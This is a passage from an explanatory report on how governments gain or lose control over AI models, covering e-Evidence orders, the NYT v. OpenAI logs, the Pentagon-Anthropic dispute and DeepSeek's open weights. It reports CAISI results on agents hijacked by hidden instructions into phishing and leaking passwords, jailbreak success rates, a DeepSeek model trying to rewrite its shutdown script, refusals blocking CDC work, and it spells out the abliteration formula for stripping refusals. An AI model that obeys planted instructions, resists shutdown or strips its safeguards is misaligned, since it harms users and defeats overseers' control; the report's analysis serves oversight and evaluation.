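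A company's prompts may fall under both laws because they can contain personal data, such as an employee's name, and non-personal data, such as the recipe for a new alloy. Server location matters for the recipe because the Data Act protects non-personal data only if it is held in the EU. A provider with logs in Frankfurt therefore has an additional argument against disclosure before an American judge. The judge can still order it, and the provider must then break either US or EU law.

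### Europe's own reach

The EU has given its members similar powers over data abroad. Since 18 August 2026, its e-Evidence Regulation, adopted in 2023, has allowed a prosecutor or judge in one member state to order a service provider in another to produce or preserve electronic evidence, wherever the data is stored. De Bilbao cited the regulation to the French inquiry as a sign that democracies were moving in the same direction as the CLOUD Act.

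Companies from outside the EU that offer services there must also appoint a representative or an office in the Union to receive these orders. They normally have ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. Authorities can demand subscriber details for any criminal offence, but they can demand contents only for more serious offences, generally those with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and only with a judge's approval. A provider that doesn't comply can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover. If obeying would break the law of a country outside the EU, the provider can object and a court must review the conflict.

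The regulation may not cover every AI service. Besides communication services, it applies to services that process data for users if storage is a defining part of the service. There is a good case that this includes ChatGPT, because it saves conversations so that users can return to them. The case is weaker for a developer interface that discards each prompt after answering, and its provider would have little data to hand over.

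OpenAI's presence on the European market is therefore more useful to a German prosecutor investigating a user in Munich than a German data centre would be. Under the regulation, orders should also preferably go to the company that decides how personal data is used before they go to its cloud supplier, and for the assistant in Frankfurt that company is the insurer.

### The ChatGPT logs in New York

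The largest known legal demand for AI conversations came from The New York Times, which sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in a federal court in New York in December 2023. The newspaper wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often the model reproduced its articles or helped users avoid paying for them. OpenAI normally deleted conversations within 30 days after a user removed them, and the Times argued that evidence was disappearing.

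On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. The order affected ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team users and businesses using OpenAI's programming interface on ordinary terms. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise (for large organisations), ChatGPT Edu (for universities) or programming interface customers with zero data retention agreements.

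These exemptions depended on the product and the contract, not on the country. If a person in Munich with a free account deleted a conversation about an illness, they could not make OpenAI erase it, although European law gives people a right to erasure. A company in Chicago with a zero-retention agreement was exempt, and OpenAI had no log of its conversations to keep. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, but complied while it appealed. Its duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to preserve the data it had already set aside.

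The parties also disputed which logs the plaintiffs could see. The plaintiffs first asked for 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of a random sample of 20 million. In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI offered instead to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that appeared relevant. It argued that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case.

Wang rejected this on 7 November and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing information that could identify users. She considered the conversations relevant even if they contained no copied articles, because OpenAI's defence depended partly on how people ordinarily used ChatGPT. A protective order limited who could see the conversations. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. The sample came from consumer conversations between December 2022 and November 2024,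 so it was separate from most of what OpenAI had kept under the preservation order.

A large random sample of conversations can reveal more about a model than the logs obtained by a warrant for one suspect's account. With 20 million conversations, an expert can estimate how often the model copied an article, refused a request or gave a certain kind of advice in real use. Laboratory tests cannot fully reproduce this, because nobody can predict everything users will ask. But the logs describe only past behaviour. When Stein ruled in January 2026, the newest conversations in the sample were more than a year old, and OpenAI had replaced the models behind many of them.

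### Orders for logs and orders to developers

The Times also obtained access to OpenAI's training data, which an ordinary request for a customer's data would not provide. Its experts searched the training data on computers that OpenAI had set up for them, and by November 2024 they had spent more than 150 hours doing so. They had this access because OpenAI was the defendant, and each side in an American lawsuit can demand material relevant to the dispute, including a company's internal records.

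A demand for a customer's data and a demand to the developer about its own conduct therefore have very different results.

| What a government might want | Order for a customer's data | Demand to the developer about its own conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Yes, if the company kept them and can read them | Possible, if relevant |
| Names, payments and login times | Yes | Possible, if relevant |
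| Weights | Generally no | Possible, but a court would probably restrict access |
| Training records | No | Yes, if relevant |
| Safety tests and incident reports | No | Yes, if relevant |
| Power to change or stop the model | No | Not from the demand itself, but possibly from a later judgment or settlement |

Weights are a partial exception in the first column because customers sometimes store their own. If a criminal group trained an open-weight model to write scam messages and kept it on AWS, prosecutors could probably get the weights with a warrant, as part of the customer's stored files. AWS also stores Anthropic's weights, but prosecutors would need probable cause to believe that these were evidence of a crime. Even then, the warrant would let them seize a copy as evidence, but not decide how AWS ran the service.

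An order for logs can produce only what the provider has kept. American investigators can ask a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while they seek a warrant, but this does not recover prompts the provider never stored. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 therefore created records that an order could reach.

To learn how a developer handled a dangerous failure, a regulator needs internal records more than conversations. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

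The FTC is using its long-standing power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. For example, it might be deceptive for a company to promise safeguards that it knew did not work. The power applies to companies and their dealings with consumers, so investigators can ask for an internal report on Fable 5 whether the failure occurred on a server in Virginia or in Stockholm. Sweden could not have obtained the same report by searching the Stockholm data centre, since Anthropic had no reason to keep it there. The EU can also demand information from developers, but that power comes from the AI Act.

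An investigation can lead to an order that changes a model, although a subpoena alone does not. In 2021 the FTC reached a settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models it had trained on users' photos. Anthropic has acknowledged that the current investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

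## Closed models on isolated government networks

A cloud company that runs a closed model can withdraw it from every customer in one evening, as AWS did with Fable 5 in June. The Pentagon instead ran Claude on isolated networks that Anthropic could not reach, and in 2026 it fought the company in two courts over how much control Anthropic still had. The United States is both the host state and Anthropic's home state, so the Pentagon had legal powers that a foreign customer would lack.

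### The two uses that Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic trains for national security work. These models are less likely than the commercial versions to refuse to work with classified material. Their usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

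In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* explains that current models are too unreliable for such weapons, and that such surveillance violates fundamental rights. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

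Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced the label. He formalized it on 3 March under two statutes that let the Pentagon exclude suppliers whose products someone might sabotage or manipulate. The Pentagon also cancelled a contract worth up to $200 million, and OpenAI agreed to supply the military with its own models, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

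Anthropic had to challenge each statute in a different court, and the results conflict. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the first designation. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that the statute was aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open contract dispute.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the statute behind this designation is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that the person needs no bad motive. The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Their ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full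 appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The evidence about remote control

The Pentagon's main justification was a four-page memorandum dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic. He wrote that the company was seeking an "operational veto" through its contract terms, and warned that it could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

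Anthropic answered the warning with a sworn declaration from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector work, describing the technical details of the deployment. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the company has "no back door or remote kill switch" and that its staff cannot log in to a Pentagon system to alter or disable a running model. Engineers with security clearance may work on a deployed model, but only if the Pentagon gives them access and supervises them.

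A deployed Claude model's weights also stay the same until someone replaces the whole model. Anthropic cannot send a replacement over the network on its own. The government and its cloud provider must first approve the new version, and both test it.

Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the tool cannot block a request or affect the model's answer. The safeguards in the commercial version of Claude can intervene.

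Most of this evidence comes from an Anthropic employee with an obvious interest in the case. But the Pentagon controlled the networks and could easily have disproved his account if it were false. Lin found no description in the Pentagon's records of how a back door would work. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he filed another declaration, in which he dropped this claim and discussed updates instead. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". There is therefore almost no evidence that Anthropic could switch off a deployed model.

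### The evidence for a veto

The government also relied on three incidents. The first was a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two prohibitions. That requirement would have given Anthropic a say over particular operations, at least in principle. Anthropic denies that it ever asked for an approval role, and it offered to add a sentence to the contract giving up any such veto. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any power over operations beyond the usage restrictions.

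The second incident followed the American operation of 3 January that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to press reports that Anthropic put into the court record, the company had raised concerns about Claude's role in the operation with Palantir, the contractor whose software the military was using. Michael wrote that this made officials doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. The record does not show what Anthropic asked Palantir, and Michael identified no attempt to stop the military from using Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

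In the third case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, found in 2025 that Claude was refusing some of its prompts. The CDC was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. The government's lawyer, James Harlow, said at a hearing on 30 July that a similar refusal could endanger soldiers or civilians, according to Parloff's live report, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

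The CDC case is the most useful of the three, even though it did not involve Claude Gov. It shows how a developer's safeguards can block legitimate government work without anyone intending harm or touching the customer's network. Isolating the network would not remove a refusal that the developer had trained into the model's weights.

### The power to train the next version

The government had a stronger case when it argued about updates instead of remote control. Harlow argued that a soldier can take a rifle apart to check that the factory built it as ordered, but nobody can inspect a model's weights that way. Each new version would give Anthropic another chance to add a restriction without telling the Pentagon. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic influences Claude by training each version. The Pentagon could avoid this influence only by keeping its old model, and the court wrote that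 the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

Anthropic replied that a saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms quietly and then tampered with the model. This answers the charge of sabotage well, but it doesn't address the more ordinary possibility that a company sincerely believes Claude is unsafe for autonomous weapons and trains the next Claude to refuse such work. The majority made a similar point when it said the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

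However, the argument applies to every developer of closed models. The government conceded to Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon still depended on a private company's training decisions after it switched to a supplier it trusted more.

Testing offers some protection. Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model, its own testers and the cloud providers give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of other models and people. Anthropic does not supervise these tests. Lin noted that the government's records contained no explanation of why such tests would miss a hidden bias.

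They could miss a rare one. Suppose a model refuses a certain kind of request with probability p. If a tester makes n independent attempts, the chance of seeing no refusal at all is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

If a model refuses one in 1,000 requests, 1,000 test requests would miss the refusal about 37% of the time, and 3,000 would miss it about 5% of the time. These figures assume that the tests include the kind of prompt that triggers the refusal. If the model refuses only when a prompt mentions a particular weapon, and no test mentions it, running more of the same tests will not reveal the refusal.

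The government was therefore right that it depended on Anthropic's training even on an isolated network. But this did not give Anthropic a veto over operations, because it could not stop an attack that was under way. It could only influence how a later model would behave, and the Pentagon could test that model first and decline to install it.

Commentators on the two rulings divide in the same way. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that took Anthropic's side, warns that the appeals ruling lets the government coerce companies over their contract terms.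 Judge Karen Henderson similarly wrote in her dissent from that ruling that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

### How isolation divides the five powers

| Power | What the Pentagon had | What Anthropic kept |
|---|---|---|
| See records of use | Prompts, answers and risk scores, held by the Pentagon or its contractors | No access |
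| Test the model | Tests of behaviour before each version went into use | Knowledge of how it had trained the model |
| Learn of changes | A right to approve every new version | Knowledge of what it had changed in training |
| Change behaviour | The instructions and software around the model | Trained refusals and further training |
| Stop the model | The ability to switch it off | The choice of whether to supply another version |

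The Pentagon's main gains over an ordinary cloud customer were in control over records, updates and stopping the model. Fable 5's users received a new safety classifier in July whether they wanted it or not, whereas Claude on the Pentagon's networks would have stayed the same until officials approved a change. Officials could also keep every prompt for an investigation without having to request records from Anthropic or AWS.

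The Pentagon gained less control over the model's behaviour. It could rewrite the system prompt, for example to tell Claude that the user was an authorised intelligence analyst. If Claude still refused a request, changing that would have required further training, which Anthropic did for Claude Gov. Holding an encrypted or contractually protected copy of a model does not give a customer the training data, methods or staff to do this.

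Isolation also left Anthropic with no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. If an analyst had used Claude to build files on a million Americans, the model might have refused, but Anthropic would not have seen the request. The company could sue, end the agreement or withhold the next version only if it learned of the breach some other way. Scientific American raises the same difficulty over targeting. When Claude runs inside Palantir's software on a classified network, Anthropic may be unable to tell where analysis ends and the selection of targets begins.

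The Pentagon had reason to fight hard over terms Anthropic could not enforce, because officials and contractors generally have to follow the contracts they sign, even when the other side cannot watch them. Michael also treated the terms as a sign of what Anthropic might do in future.

Pentagon officials could have switched Claude off in March, but removing it was slow because people had built their work around it. Hegseth called Anthropic a threat to national security, yet required it to keep providing its services for up to six months. Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during the transition. The Pentagon told its offices to remove Claude within 180 days, and Harlow said in July that the removal would be finished by 30 September.

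### Whether a foreign government could get the same

Google offers foreign governments something close to the Pentagon's arrangement. It sells racks of servers that can run its cloud software and Gemini models with no connection to the internet or to Google. Customers for its disconnected service include NATO, Singapore and Britain's Ministry of Defence. The lack of a connection would have been a large advantage in a crisis like that of June, because Google could not have shut down the racks remotely even if the US government had ordered it to withdraw Gemini from its public cloud.

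The customer's further control depends on how the system is installed, including who holds the encryption keys. If only the ministry holds the keys to its stored data, it can keep prompts and answers from Google. If Google separately protected the model's weights with confidential computing, the ministry could run Gemini in its own building but not copy, examine or retrain it. The ministry's researchers could test the model from the outside, as the Pentagon's did, but would need Google's consent to examine its internals.

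A disconnected rack can depend on its supplier even if it has no kill switch. If the software needs a new licence file every year, Google could end the service by not providing one. If only Google's engineers could replace failed parts, withdrawing them would end the service more gradually. A government that wants to keep using the model during a dispute therefore needs the right to run it indefinitely, its own trained operators and a stock of spare parts. The operators should preferably not be American, since the US government can give orders to its citizens abroad.

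Updates have to arrive on a physical disk or through a controlled one-way link. The customer can hold each one back until its own tests are finished, as the Pentagon could, but it cannot make Google prepare the next update.

American export rules still apply after the rack arrives. The weights of Fable 5 reached Stockholm without any reported difficulty before the June order, so sending a model to an ally may need no special permission in normal times. The Commerce Department can change that quickly with a letter. Under terms like those of June, Google would need a licence to ship a new version of Gemini to Singapore. If Commerce also applied the terms to the customer, a ministry might need American permission to pass its copy to another agency in the same country. Washington would have trouble enforcing such terms against an allied government that kept using an old copy on its own machines,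 but it could easily stop Google from delivering a new one.

A foreign ministry would also have less influence over the developer than the Pentagon has. Hegseth could threaten to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, but Singapore has no such power over an American company. The Pentagon could also exclude Anthropic from work for thousands of other contractors. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures there would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government did not rebut this. The Pentagon still did not get the two restrictions removed. A ministry with one contract could cancel it or go to court. It would have to decide before signing which uses, tests and updates to get in writing.

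The location of the machines does matter here, because a government needs to control the building and the network to keep the supplier out. But it could have much the same control in an embassy or on a military base abroad. It would lose most of the benefit if it put the machines in an ordinary commercial data centre at home and let an American company run them.

### The costs of keeping the developer out

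Models on isolated networks quickly become outdated. A network that installed Claude Opus 4.6 when Anthropic released it in February 2026 and accepted no updates would have missed Opus 4.8 and, by November, Opus 5.5. An old model may be good enough for summarising reports, but it is a poor defence against an attacker who uses the latest one. The Pentagon told Lin that it needed the newest models.

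The old model also keeps its weaknesses. Anthropic could deploy Fable 5's new classifier to all its customers itself. On an isolated network, the host would have had to learn of the bypass, then obtain, test and install the classifier. Until then, anyone on the network who knew the bypass could have used it. Isolation reduces the number of people who can try, but those who still can include employees with access to secret information.

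Nobody outside the host can watch for this kind of misuse. On the Pentagon's networks, only the Pentagon and its contractors could search the records for the kind of attack that Anthropic's 30-day rule was meant to reveal. Claude Gov's risk scores would help them find a disloyal employee if somebody read them.

Misuse that the leadership has ordered is harder to detect, so isolation can weaken the public's control over the government while giving the government more control over the model. If a defence ministry used a model to spy on the country's own citizens, the ministry would hold all the evidence. A developer that sees no prompts could not refuse to continue or warn anyone. The country's courts, parliament or independent inspectors would need the authority and security clearances to read the logs.

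Finally, the host has to find the model's faults itself. In August and September 2025, Anthropic's evaluations missed a decline in Claude's answers that users of the public service were complaining about. A secret network has fewer users, and they cannot post examples online for others to compare. The Pentagon could use the cloud providers' testers as well as its own, and Britain has its AI Security Institute. A smaller state could buy the same server racks more easily than it could hire such testers, and it would need them again for every new version. Without them, it would have to install updates trusting the developer's assurances or keep running a model whose faults it had not found.

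## DeepSeek's downloadable models run outside China

The Pentagon could keep Anthropic off its networks but could not retrain Claude. Anyone can retrain DeepSeek's models because the Chinese developer publishes their weights, mostly under the MIT licence, which lets users copy, alter and sell them. DeepSeek also runs the models through its own app, website and programming interface. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) treats the hosted service and the downloads as separate channels, and a foreign government has very different powers over each.

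### The app and Italy's block

DeepSeek stores its app users' data on servers in China, according to its privacy policy. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that Americans' data travelled there through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government classifies as a Chinese military company. DeepSeek decides which version of the model answers users, and Chinese authorities can get access to the app's logs more easily than anyone else.

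Downloaded weights cannot send data to DeepSeek. If a hospital in Milan runs DeepSeek's R1 model on its own server, the prompts stay there unless the hospital's other software sends them elsewhere. The hospital could also rent R1 from an American cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon, which began offering it in late January 2025.

In the same week, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against the app. On 28 January it asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected and whether they stored it in China. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to immediately stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

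Italy hosted none of DeepSeek's servers, but it could act because DeepSeek offered a service to people in Italy and most of them got the app through two American companies that obey Italian regulators. South Korea used the same kind of power to change the service. Its privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had been sending users' prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek suspended downloads in South Korea in February 2025 and resumed them in April, after stopping those transfers.

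The Garante's order did not affect the weights. An Italian programmer could still download R1 from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and an Italian company could still rent it from Microsoft. Leaving the weights available was reasonable because the Garante was worried about personal data going to China, and a local copy sends none there. But if it had been worried about R1's answers, such as false medical advice or help with a cyberattack, blocking the app would have left Italians many other ways to get them.

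### The American evaluations

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, has published the most detailed government tests of DeepSeek's models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) explains that CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own machines. Its findings therefore reflect the weights, not DeepSeek's servers in China.

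| Published | DeepSeek models | Comparison models | What CAISI measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | Ability, cost, hijacking, harmful requests, political narratives |
| December 2025 | R1-0528, as a comparison for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 and others | Ability, political narratives |
| May 2026 | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6 | Ability, cost |
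| July 2026 | V4, as a comparison for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and others | Ability, hijacking, harmful requests |

In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. In September 2025, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In CAISI's simulated offices, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

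CAISI also made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get past a model's refusals. R1-0528 answered 94% of them, while the American models answered 8%. On politically sensitive questions, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The political difference looks smaller in absolute terms. V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models, according to Ticong. In the December test, CAISI also found Kimi K2 Thinking heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. An Italian ministry that tested a model only in Italian could easily underestimate how often its Chinese-speaking users would get slanted or censored answers.

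CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro in April and judged it about eight months behind the American frontier, but published nothing then about hijacking or political narratives. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives some indication of V4's security because it used V4 as a comparison model. GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than the other open-weight models in the test. It also answered fewer sensitive biological questions than the other Chinese models, though many more than the American ones. Publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2, so Chinese open-weight models are not necessarily as easy to hijack as R1-0528 was.

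As of early December 2026, V4 Pro is the latest DeepSeek model with its own evaluation on NIST's list. CAISI tested it around the time of its preview on 24 April. DeepSeek's running list of releases (DeepSeek, 2025) shows a general release of V4 Pro on 13 August and two versions of a newer model, V4.1-Flash, in September and October. CAISI's only published figures on DeepSeek and political narratives are for models at least a year old.

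### Objections to the method

The Commerce Department presented the first evaluation as a victory. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". This is a reason to look closely at what CAISI chose to measure, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong. CAISI counted only the Chinese government's narratives, so its results cannot show that the American models are politically neutral.

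Eric Hartford, a programmer who modifies open models so that they don't refuse requests, accused CAISI in a post titled *The Demonization of DeepSeek* of blurring the difference between the app, which sends data to China, and a local copy, which does not. He also wrote that CAISI had presented no evidence of malicious code in the weights. He is right on both points, although CAISI's figures on hijacking and jailbreaks apply to local copies too.

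The safety comparisons are also uneven. In the July tests, CAISI ran the American models with the safety classifiers their developers normally use, but ran V4 without added safeguards. CAISI acknowledges that DeepSeek's own service might give different results, especially on safety. The difference can be large. In a test by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews.

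CAISI's choice is still the right one for a ministry that plans to download the model, because the ministry will get the weights without DeepSeek's filters, but it is a poor guide for someone choosing between DeepSeek's app and ChatGPT. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Concordia's tests of DeepSeek's latest model found stronger safety controls than in earlier versions, though the model could still exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

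A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department writes in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the Commerce Department held the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do. A foreign government that relied on American testers would have had to wait those months, though it could have downloaded the same weights and run its own tests on the day of the release.

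### Behaviour that travels with the weights

DeepSeek's app censors in two ways. Early users often saw it begin an answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, then delete the text and apologise. A filter on DeepSeek's servers did this, and downloaded copies don't include it. The R1 model also learned in training to avoid certain subjects or repeat official positions, and downloaded copies retain this behaviour because it is in the weights.

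In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that politically sensitive words in a request could also make R1's code less secure. It ran the full open-weight model without DeepSeek's filters and asked it to write software, adding irrelevant details to some requests. R1 wrote code with security flaws for 19% of requests with no politically sensitive words. When CrowdStrike said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%.

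R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. It often planned the whole program in its written reasoning before refusing to write it. No server in China could have blocked the code, so the refusal must have come from the model's weights. CrowdStrike suggested that R1 had been trained to respond negatively to these words, to satisfy Chinese rules on political content, and that this had also affected its code. CrowdStrike didn't accuse DeepSeek of adding the flaws deliberately.

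CrowdStrike sells security products and benefits when companies worry about AI. Its figure for Tibet is also one of the largest increases among the many word combinations it tested, and the most extreme of many noisy measurements usually exaggerate the true effect. CAISI's evaluations neither confirm nor refute the result, because they did not compare the security of R1's code with and without political details. A laboratory with no commercial interest in the result could make that comparison, since the weights CrowdStrike used are still available. The evidence for the refusals is stronger than the evidence for the flawed code, because many other users and researchers have seen R1 avoid the same subjects.

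Some biases are harder to notice than a refusal. *Hawkish AI?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, examined a DeepSeek model's foreign-policy advice and found that it leaned towards escalation. CSIS recommends that national security agencies keep testing the models they use and retrain them on examples chosen by experts. Agencies can retrain a model only if they hold its weights or its developer offers retraining.

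### Freezing, testing and retraining

A ministry that downloaded R1 in January 2025 can still run that exact version, regardless of any changes DeepSeek has since made to its app. It can also use its copy as the trusted reference needed to test whether a model has been substituted.

Researchers can test a downloadable model more deeply than a closed one. They can read the numbers passing between its layers and repeat a test years later on identical weights. They can also supply the first words of an answer, for example by making R1 begin with "The subjects I may not discuss are", and see how it continues. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used a method of this kind to map the subjects that a smaller version of R1 avoided. They found signs that it had memorised answers in line with the Communist Party's positions.

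The ministry can also retrain the model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 meant to answer questions that the original avoided. The company's experts listed about 300 subjects censored in China. Perplexity then collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages and trained R1 further on factual answers. It tested the new model on more than 1,000 questions and reported that the evasions had almost disappeared and that scores in mathematics and reasoning had hardly changed.

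Microsoft released its own version, MAI-DS-R1, two months later. Microsoft trained it on about 350,000 examples on subjects where people had reported bias, and another 110,000 on safety. According to Microsoft, the model answered 99.3% of prompts on blocked subjects, 2.2 times as many as the original R1, which implies that R1 answered about 45%. R1 1776 did about as well as Microsoft's version. Microsoft also reported that its model produced about half as much harmful content as R1 and performed similarly in reasoning and programming.

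Both companies tested their own models, and a model that answers a question may still answer it inaccurately. In independent tests, Rager and colleagues found that a smaller version of R1 1776 resisted their attempts to bring out censorship, but that refusals in line with the Party's positions returned when they compressed the weights, as operators often do to save money. The retraining had apparently suppressed the old behaviour without removing it entirely, and a ministry that tested the full model but installed a compressed one would have missed these refusals.

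Retraining also gives the new trainer influence over the model. Perplexity's staff chose the 300 subjects and decided what counted as a factual answer. They named the model R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. A government that uses it replaces some of DeepSeek's judgments with those of an American company. To apply its own judgments, the government has to collect examples and retrain the model itself.

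### What the holder still lacks

A model's weights do not show what data it was trained on. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* finds that DeepSeek has partly described how it gathered data for V3, the base model for R1, but has not made clear which data it collected itself from the web and which came from existing public datasets. DeepSeek has acknowledged that the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. A ministry can test whether R1 makes a false claim, but it cannot look up the training documents that led to the claim.

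This matters most for backdoors, such as hidden training that makes a model write unsafe code when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. In a report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the CCP warn that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). CAISI has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists backdoors in foreign models among the things the center should look for. Having the weights makes the search easier, but nobody can yet inspect a model of this size and certify that it has no backdoor.

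The safeguards trained into the weights are easy to remove. One method, called abliteration, doesn't need a single example of a harmful answer. Researchers give the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and compare the numbers inside it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, r, associated with refusing. They scale r to length 1 and then alter the weights so that each layer's output x becomes

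x′ = x − (x · r) r.

x · r measures how much of the output points towards refusal, and subtracting that part leaves none. The model can no longer represent refusal in the usual way, so it usually answers, and it keeps most of its other abilities. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) demonstrated this on 13 open models. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3, a much more capable Chinese model, would cost a few thousand dollars of computing. Microsoft could remove political refusals from R1 because anyone can download and edit the model's weights, which also lets criminals remove its other refusals.

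Running a large model also takes expensive hardware. R1 has 671 billion weights, which need 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, and users' conversations need more. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so operators normally use a server with eight of them. The largest machine that AWS rented out in its European Sovereign Cloud in May 2026 had 192 gigabytes. The ministry also needs skilled staff. If it relies on an American cloud company for both the hardware and the staff, it gives up part of the control it gained.

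### The distance from the best closed models

A government that chooses an open-weight model to keep control gives up some capability, but less than it used to. CAISI found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old, although in DeepSeek's own tests it performed about as well as models only two months old. V4 Pro was far behind GPT-5.5 on some practical tasks. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

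The gap has narrowed fastest in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, while open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten. CAISI reports that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, later scored 32% in a joint British and American test on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building an attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.2 had scored 21%, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%.

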